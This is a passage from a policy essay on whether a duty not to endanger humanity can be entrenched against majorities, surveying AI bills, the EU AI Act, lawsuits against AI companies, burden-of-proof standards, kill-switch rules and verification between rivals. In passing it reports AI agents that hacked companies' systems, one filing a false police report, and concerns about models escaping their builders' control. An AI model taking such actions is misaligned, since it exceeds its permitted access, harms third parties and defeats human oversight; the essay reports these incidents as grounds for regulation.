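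Even the second duty limits what a liberal society can tolerate. In *The Limits of Tolerance and Responsibility*, Kolednjak points out that classic defenders of tolerance, such as John Stuart Mill, assumed that people's actions had limited effects and that others could repair the harm. On Jonas's view, tolerance ranks below responsibility for the future. This is reasonable for laboratories, since nobody has to tolerate an experiment that might kill everyone, but it would be dangerous to apply it to opinions. People who campaign for the licence aren't endangering anyone, and they may be the ones who point out a regulator's mistake.

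### Why voters should choose the risk

Cremer and Kemp conclude that "choosing which risks to take must be a democratic endeavour". They mainly criticise an approach to existential risk that combines longtermism, utilitarianism and transhumanism, the view that exploring ways of living beyond the human would be valuable. They point out that few people hold all these views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

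What counts as a disaster depends partly on values. Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it lives fairly and sustainably for a billion years but never reaches technological maturity. Many people would call that a success. Someone who accepts the definition has a reason to build risky machines that other people would refuse to build, so experts can't settle whether to build them just by measuring the risks more accurately.

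Cremer and Kemp want policies for reducing risk to go through deliberative assemblies, where ordinary citizens hear evidence and debate it before deciding, and then to win approval from a wider public. Their first reason is that humanity's future belongs to everyone. They also expect diverse groups to make better decisions, citing models in which a varied group of problem-solvers beats a group of individually better ones. And they think voters provide a fail-safe, because people are unlikely to approve a risk that could kill them.

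The argument about diversity is the weakest. The models describe people searching for the best answer to a shared problem, but voters may disagree about what a good answer would be. The fail-safe has more evidence. Democracies seldom suffer famines, and citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures. Cremer and Kemp also note that experts often complain that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified food. If the experts are right, this caution does harm too, so it shows only that voters can restrain a reckless government. Famine also differs from extinction because hungry voters can remove the government that caused it, whereas a gamble with extinction looks harmless until it fails and leaves no voters.

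### People without a vote

The usual reply to Cremer and Kemp is that the unborn have no vote. About 130 million babies are born each year, so within about 62 years more people will be born than are now alive. If humanity survives, they will inherit what today's voters decide. They can't attend an assembly. Some countries have created offices to speak for future generations, but the officials can only guess what those generations would want. Their guesses might be too cautious or not cautious enough, since future people would also enjoy the machine's benefits.

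People who are alive but have no vote raise a simpler problem. Children can't vote, and neither can most of the people at risk if one country licenses the machine. If every American voted for the licence, about 96 percent of humanity would still face a risk they had no part in choosing. We usually defend majority rule on the ground that people should govern themselves, but here the voters would mostly be governing other people. The lawyer can therefore oppose the waiver on democratic grounds, without claiming to know better than the voters what is good for them.

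A world referendum would include foreigners, but it would still leave out children and the unborn.

### Putting the duty beyond a majority

Constitutions already protect some rights from majorities, which lawyers call entrenchment. In the United States, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Germany's Basic Law goes further and forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic principles of human dignity and democracy. Its drafters remembered March 1933, when the German parliament, surrounded by Nazi stormtroopers, voted by the constitutionally required two-thirds majority to let Hitler's government make laws without it.

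A democracy may limit its own power because a majority that abolishes elections takes away the power of every later majority, including one that regrets the decision. Extinction would take away that power permanently. By contrast, a parliament that refuses a licence leaves the next parliament free to grant it, although some people will die because of the delay.

Because a failed gamble is irreversible, frequent votes are also dangerous. Suppose a new parliament sits every four years, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of approving a gamble with extinction. The chance that at least one of the 25 parliaments in a century approves it is

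1 − 0.9²⁵ = 0.93

or 93 percent. If a two-thirds requirement cut each parliament's chance to 1 percent, the total would fall to 22 percent. Opponents of the gamble have to win every vote, while supporters need to win only once.

Critics of entrenchment object that it lets past generations bind later ones and lets a minority block what most people want. If the machine turned out to be safe, just over a third of the members of parliament could still keep everyone else from getting the cures. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron adds that judges also disagree about rights and settle their disagreements by voting. The judges who considered the legality of nuclear weapons in 1996 split seven to seven on the hardest question.

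These objections apply to every entrenched right, but violations of an existential duty may also be harder to recognize. People can see that a government has closed a newspaper, even if they disagree about whether it was justified, but they may not be able to tell whether a machine endangers humanity until it has killed them. A rule against creating more than a 0.1 percent risk would leave whoever estimates the risk to settle most of the dispute.

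Suppose half the experts put a machine's risk at one in 10,000 and the other half at one in ten. The average is about 5 percent, fifty times the limit. But a government that wanted the machine could appoint its advisers from the first half and license it without amending the constitution. The majority would have waived the duty in practice. To prevent this, the entrenched rule must also cover disagreement among experts, for instance by requiring the builder to answer the most serious warnings before anyone may use the machine.

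The German court's approach to Kalkar suggests that the constitution could entrench the principle and a standard of proof, while officials could revise their assessment of each machine as knowledge improved. Entrenching a ban on a named technology would be unwise, because the ban might remain long after people had made the technology safe.

A duty not to endanger humanity suits entrenchment much better than a duty to preserve it. Like most entrenched rights, it mainly forbids actions, so the state can comply by refusing a licence or closing its own laboratory. An entrenched duty to minimise the total risk of extinction would give judges a reason to review every budget. If only the duty not to endanger were entrenched, legislatures could still pay for telescopes and vaccines under ordinary laws, and voters could argue about how much to spend.

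### One rule, several reasons

An entrenched rule also has to survive disagreement about why humanity matters. Rawls thought citizens of a free country would always disagree about religion and what makes a life good, so a constitution shouldn't depend on any single answer. But citizens can each find reasons within their own beliefs to support the same political principles, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

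He distinguished it from a truce. Two churches may tolerate each other only because neither is strong enough to win, and that peace ends when one of them grows. If each believes that persecution is wrong, the peace can last even when one becomes dominant. The distinction matters for a rule that voters may not waive, because the rule has to hold even when its supporters are strong enough to break it.

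Many people could accept a rule that nobody may create a serious risk of human extinction for the sake of other benefits. A Christian might say that we have no right to destroy what God made. A contractualist would object to such a risk on behalf of the people who would die. Someone persuaded by Scheffler would want later generations to carry on the things we value. Even an anti-natalist could agree, since the rule protects people who are already alive.

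The economist is the least reliable supporter of a fixed rule, because a large enough benefit would outweigh the risk. But concern for welfare can also justify such a rule. Builders and politicians tend to overestimate the benefits of their own projects, so a society that makes a new calculation each time may do worse than one that keeps to a cautious limit. An economist who accepts this can support the rule even when a particular calculation favours an exception. That support is still less secure than the Christian's, because it depends on evidence that the rule does better on average.

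The consensus covers less than Jonas wanted. People would probably disagree about whether everyone may freely choose to have no more children, and about how much living people must give up to reduce natural risks. Shulman and Thornley expected voters to reject very large sacrifices for the far future.

Disagreement about facts is harder to handle than disagreement about values. Rawls wanted citizens to settle constitutional questions using reasons that others could accept, including the findings of science when these aren't controversial, but findings about a new and dangerous machine are controversial. Before they know which side they will be on, citizens would have to agree on what to do when experts are divided. Someone who expects to need the cure may not accept that the machine should be refused in that case. Promising a prompt review and serious funding for safer treatments would give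 that person a better reason to agree.

### What the polls can tell us

Voters seem to dislike catastrophic risks. Cremer and Kemp report little public support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action against a climate catastrophe, though they warn that surveys about catastrophic risks are hard to interpret. They add that citizens who discuss such a risk at length often become more concerned about it and more willing to act.

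These findings suggest that a politician could propose strict limits on a catastrophic technology without losing most voters. They are much weaker evidence that voters would accept a duty to preserve humanity. Most people have nothing to gain from a nuclear war, so opposing one is easy, but someone can fear a technology and still accept the danger because it might produce a cure. People who want action on the climate may be thinking about their own homes rather than the survival of the species. As reported, neither finding involves a decision that a later majority couldn't reverse.

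Even a very large majority in favor of a rule wouldn't show that a democracy can accept a duty that majorities may not waive. If 90 percent of voters want the rule today, an ordinary law is enough. Entrenchment matters when most voters want to break the rule, and an earlier poll can't show whether they would still respect it then.

A better survey would describe a machine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone and ask whether the government should refuse it even if most voters wanted it. Pollsters could tell some people that the machine would modestly raise incomes and others that it would cure cancer. If support for refusal fell steadily as the benefits grew, people would be weighing costs and benefits as the economist does, whereas if it hardly changed, they would be treating survival more as the lawyer does. The survey would also need several wordings, since Cremer and Kemp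 report that people's answers about extinction depend heavily on the framing of the question.

People in poor countries would have to be asked as well as people in rich ones. A rule that seems like common sense to a healthy person in a rich country may strike someone in a poorer one as a way for the rich to keep cures from everyone else.

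## What current laws and bills require, and what enforcing the duty would add

Legislators have already written rules on catastrophic technologies. A few of these rules ban something regardless of its benefits. Most leave room to weigh benefits, and some let companies decide how much risk is too much.

### A ban that no benefit can lift

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and almost every state has joined it. Its members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, stockpile or acquire biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty sets no threshold of deaths and makes no exception for a country fighting for its survival. It has the form of the rule the lawyer wants, because a government can't excuse a biological weapon by arguing that it will save more lives than it takes.

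But the ban depends on the purpose of the work rather than its risk. A laboratory that grows a deadly virus to test vaccines can comply with the treaty even if the virus could easily escape. A treaty of this type wouldn't stop the machine, because the applicant wants to cure diseases. The ban was also easier for states to accept because they had little to lose. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones in 1969, and the decision didn't deprive patients of any cures.

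The closest proposal for AI is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The ban is hard to define. If it covers every machine that outperforms people, it will still apply after researchers have learned to make one safe. If it covers only machines that people can't control, someone has to decide which those are before anyone builds them, which raises the question of evidence again.

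### Fifty-one deaths and eight billion

Most laws on advanced AI define the danger by the size of the harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first law of its kind in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that happens in certain ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

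Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law sets no limit on the risk itself. A company that announced it would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction, and followed its plan, would apparently comply. An earlier California bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and the company Anthropic endorsed the milder replacement a year later, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

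SB 53's definition also treats 51 deaths and eight billion deaths as the same class of harm. A 1 percent chance of killing 51 people amounts to about 0.5 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 8,000. If a judge took "material" to mean reasonably likely, the law would cover the smaller danger and miss the larger one. German courts avoid this problem by requiring the state to act on a lower probability when the possible harm is worse.

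The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't depend on a number of deaths. Extinction clearly counts, but so could large-scale discrimination, and the Act doesn't rank one above the other. It presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, they set their own criteria for an acceptable risk. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 the Act has allowed fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide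 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on rules like these, which require companies to write and publish safety frameworks. Such rules are compatible with regulating on the ground of either a duty to preserve humanity or expected welfare, because they leave the hardest question to the developer.

One American bill settles that question. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, borrows California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. But it also uses the economist's method, defining an acceptable level of safety as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The applicant's machine is expected to cause 8 million deaths, so a cure that would save 10 million lives might be enough to pass. If it wasn't, the applicant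 could reapply with a better cure. The July text doesn't specify whether future people's lives count or how to compare deaths with dollars, so whoever applied the test would have to decide both.

All of these laws and bills restrict governments less than companies. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could therefore build the applicant's machine as a weapon without breaking any of them.

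### Who has to convince whom

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in what a builder would have to prove and when.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials who were unsure about a model could withhold approval, and the developer would have to provide better evidence. The United States already does something similar without a statute. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and released it widely only after the Trump administration agreed,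 according to the Center for American Progress. But an informal practice has no published test for a model to pass, and officials can drop it at any time.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even within the company. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

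The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models become more capable. This is a new kind of rule because it doesn't require anyone to prove that a particular model is dangerous. A regulator who can't tell whether the next model will be safe can still require it to be only a small step beyond the last one, so that evaluators have seen something like it before. The weakness is that although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, most of the other measures would not start for 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues point out.

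The FRONTIER Act relies more on private inspectors. Under the July text, a licensed outside organisation would assess the largest developers at least every six months. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or use only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Read literally, a running machine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone already presents such a risk, even if the disaster would take years, though a judge might not read it that way.

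A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, demanded even more of the government. The Next Web reported that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that would require more of builders. According to Common Dreams, it would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

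The burden of proof can determine whether a machine is banned or released. Suppose the evidence leaves a 60 percent chance that a machine is perfectly safe and a 40 percent chance that it is flawed, and a flawed machine has a one-in-100 chance of killing everyone. The overall risk is then 0.4 percent. If the builder has to prove the machine safe, this evidence will fall short and the machine will be banned, but if the government has to prove it dangerous, the machine will be released because it is more likely to be safe than not.

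None of these bills is close to becoming law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse. Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill but well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry and prefers "self-policing" (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). In September he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a largely voluntary safety accord.

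### The suit to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, and quote the industry's warnings. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

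The nonprofits are in some ways better placed than the people who tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider. The collider's physicists said it was safe, but the leaders of the companies building AI describe the danger themselves. The nonprofits can also point to harm that has already happened. Their announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, mentions AI agents that hacked private companies and one that filed a false police report. The Californian law also suits a claim made before harm occurs, because it lets a judge forbid a practice that a business only "proposes" to engage in.

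A private plaintiff can sue under the law only after losing money or property, so the risk of extinction is not enough on its own. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups may well get a hearing on that basis.

Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the plaintiffs also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. A nuisance must be unreasonable, and judges usually decide that by weighing the harm against the usefulness of the activity. When the harm hasn't happened yet, they also tend to want proof that it is very likely. A defendant could therefore answer the extinction claim by pointing to AI's use in medical research and to the lack of an agreed probability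 of extinction. The judge may find the hacking easier to deal with, and could order better containment without deciding whether AI might end humanity.

Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states want an order barring the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. The states' order would put the burden of proof on the builder without a new statute, but it would apply only to OpenAI.

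### Someone who owes the duty

A court needs somebody to give orders to, so a duty that falls on "humanity" or "the present generation" isn't enough. Recent AI legislation instead puts duties on particular companies. SB 53 places most of its obligations on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The strictest of the FRONTIER Act's three tiers applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI over three years. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would give AI firms a duty of care.

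Governments are the most important omission from current laws and bills. They also have to be responsible for the total risk, since a company that stays within its own limit can't have a duty to keep the total down.

The main objection to naming large companies is that a small one might build something just as deadly. The FRONTIER Act covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. If researchers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, it will fall below that threshold. The July text would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Lawmakers could instead define the duty by what a model can do, but then a builder might not know whether the duty applied until the model was finished.

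### Someone to speak for people not yet born

Future generations need someone to represent them mainly if everyone alive accepts a risk, or if the danger is so far off that it threatens only them.

Legal theory is unsettled on what that person could claim. Germany's Constitutional Court has held that unborn people have no individual rights, although the state has a duty to protect them. Herrler (2022), in *Human rights and climate risks for future generations*, argues that human rights can still support the duty. People with rights will live on Earth in the future, our actions now can affect those rights, and their basic needs for food, water and safety will be much like ours. We therefore have obligations today, which Herrler calls "obligations with advance effect". Other duties also work this way, since anyone who acts to respect a right acts before the effects arrive.

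Like the contractualist's reply about poisoned soil, this argument assumes that there will be people in the future, so it works badly for extinction. Herrler notices the problem but treats existential risks as threats to the conditions in which future people will live. A representative appointed to defend future people's rights would therefore have no clear client in a case about human extinction. A legislature could solve this by telling the representative to defend humanity's continued existence, whoever its members turn out to be.

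Some institutions already represent future generations in a limited way. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of their own and future generations. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations. Those bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway that the Welsh government later cancelled, but she had no power to veto it.

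Hungary went further by creating an ombudsman for future generations who, from 2008, could tell anyone damaging the environment to stop and go to court if they refused. In 2012 a new law merged the office into that of the general human rights commissioner and made the ombudsman a deputy with weaker powers. The most practical objection to such offices is that a parliament that finds them inconvenient can take away their powers, unless the constitution protects them.

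### How much proof, and from whom

Laws that make the builder prove safety are common. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. But the US Food and Drug Administration approves risky drugs when their benefits are large enough, so making the builder prove safety is compatible with the economist's approach. To enforce a duty not to endanger, the law would also need a standard that doesn't loosen when the benefits are large, such as the German requirement that the state practically exclude catastrophe.

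The US Supreme Court came close to setting a numerical threshold for significant risk in 1980, when it struck down a limit on workplace exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia. Four justices wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes significant. On that view, the applicant's risk is large enough to regulate. But the same justices required the government to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. The government would fail that test for a machine with a 60 percent chance of being perfectly safe, even though the overall risk of 0.4 percent is four times the one-in-a-thousand figure.

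A standard for extinction risk should therefore set the maximum risk separately from how confident anyone must be that the risk is below it. For example, a builder might have to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk of extinction is below one in a million. No law on AI contains a similar requirement.

The usual objection is that nobody can prove a new machine safe to such a standard, so the rule would amount to a ban. That is probably true of some machines today, and the standard may become harder to meet as machines improve. Nat Purser, of an institute that supports compulsory audits for AI developers, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why the most powerful models act as they do. A supporter of the duty can accept a ban in such cases, because a builder who can't explain what a machine will do can't credibly promise that it won't kill anyone. But people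 who would lose a cure should at least know what evidence would end the ban, which they could learn from a published standard.

Officials also have to be able to check the proof. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a plan under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small US agency, would oversee assessments of new models. It concludes that the requirement would be only as binding as the agency's capacity allows. It suggests that, with roughly five leading laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

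### Stopping the machine in time

The European Commission's power to withdraw a model can be used before extinction happens, as any useful remedy must be, and so can the emergency orders in the American bills. A shutdown order works only if someone can carry it out, so the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to turn their systems off. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

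The bill has a serious gap, because it might not have applied to the event that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into another company's systems. The break-in began during an internal test with an unreleased model, but the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Checking models only at release, as under the MONITOR Act, would also have been too late. A machine that might escape its builder has to be checked before training, or at least before its first test.

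Fines are also a weak remedy. A fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, which a company might be willing to pay if it expected to earn far more from the machine or believed it was saving the world. A court order is stronger because a judge can send people who defy it to prison.

Critics of such powers worry that a government could use them against a company it dislikes, or stop a harmless model in a panic. One answer is to let an order take effect at once but lapse unless the government soon justifies it before a judge. The FRONTIER Act already distinguishes provisional orders from final ones. For catastrophic risks, the judge should ask whether the danger is credible and whether the builder has addressed it. If the government had to prove at that stage that a disaster was likely, the order would lapse when the evidence was divided.

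### Endangerment as a crime

Criminal law can hold the people behind a company personally liable. McKinnon's proposed crime of postericide would cover intentional or reckless conduct that could cause the near-extinction of humanity, whether or not it did.

No state or international court has adopted a duty to preserve humanity. The closest existing law is on biological weapons. In the United States, anyone who knowingly develops a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life, even if nobody is hurt. Many American states also punish people who recklessly put others in danger of death, but usually as a minor offence meant for acts like firing a gun into the air. That penalty seems too light for someone who recklessly risks the lives of eight billion people.

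The International Criminal Court would be the natural place to try postericide. Its members could add the crime by a two-thirds vote, but the amendment would bind only the members that accept it, and the United States, China and Russia aren't members. Adding a new crime isn't a far-fetched idea, since Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment, in 2024. But a prosecutor in a postericide case would have to prove a danger that had not led to any harm, whereas ecocide usually leaves visible damage to show a court.

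The definition of recklessness causes a deeper problem. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have followed, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A builder on trial would argue that the risk was justified because the machine might have cured cancer. The jury would then have to weigh the cures against the danger, as an economist would. To enforce a duty that benefits can't override, the law must define the crime either as exceeding a fixed limit on risk or as building without a licence, which is much easier to prove.

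A criminal law could also discourage executives from being honest about risk. Prosecutors would need to show that an executive knew about the danger, and the best evidence would be the executive's own estimates. Company lawyers would advise executives to stop making these estimates, and the public would lose some of its best warnings. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by protecting people who promptly report a risk to the regulator and then stop the dangerous work.

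### Checking on rivals

A country gains little by refusing the licence if another country builds the same machine. Amodei gives this as one reason against stopping AI development, since he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build such a machine first. A mutual promise to stop would answer this objection only if each side could check that the other was keeping it.

States have accepted inspections for some weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency measures nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit declared chemical plants, and lets one member demand an inspection of another's undeclared sites at short notice. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it by running a secret weapons programme. The United States rejected a draft inspection plan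 in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to be quick compared with the thing it is meant to catch. Suppose inspectors have a 50 percent chance each year of discovering a secret project. If the project takes three years, the chance that it escapes notice is

0.5³ = 12.5 percent

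but if it takes six months, the chance is about 71 percent. Enriching uranium takes large plants and usually years of work, which helps inspectors. Growing a pathogen takes a small laboratory.

Training an advanced AI falls between the two. It needs buildings full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a rival can probably find the site. It is harder to tell from outside whether the chips are training a forbidden model or doing permitted work, and inspectors who looked inside could learn valuable secrets. Better training methods would also make the project smaller and easier to hide.

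No treaty provides for inspections of this kind. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response. The bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. The US government would learn more about its own country's companies, which is a necessary start, but the bill wouldn't let the United States and China check on each other.

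### Where the conditions have been accepted

| Condition | Who has accepted it, and for what | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A named duty-holder | California and the EU, for developers of advanced AI; nearly all states, for biological weapons | Governments' own AI projects, and someone to answer for the total risk |
| Someone to speak for future people | The Philippine Supreme Court, for forests; Wales, with power to advise; Hungary until 2012, with power to sue | A protected office that can go to court over extinction |
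| Proof of safety from the builder | German courts, for nuclear plants; the United States, for medicines | A published limit on extinction risk that benefits can't loosen |
| Remedies that act beforehand | The EU, which can restrict or withdraw AI models | Checks before training and internal testing; several US bills would add some |
| Criminal liability | The United States, for making biological weapons | Postericide, which no state or court has adopted |
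| Verification between rivals | Members of the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties | Inspections for biological weapons and for AI |
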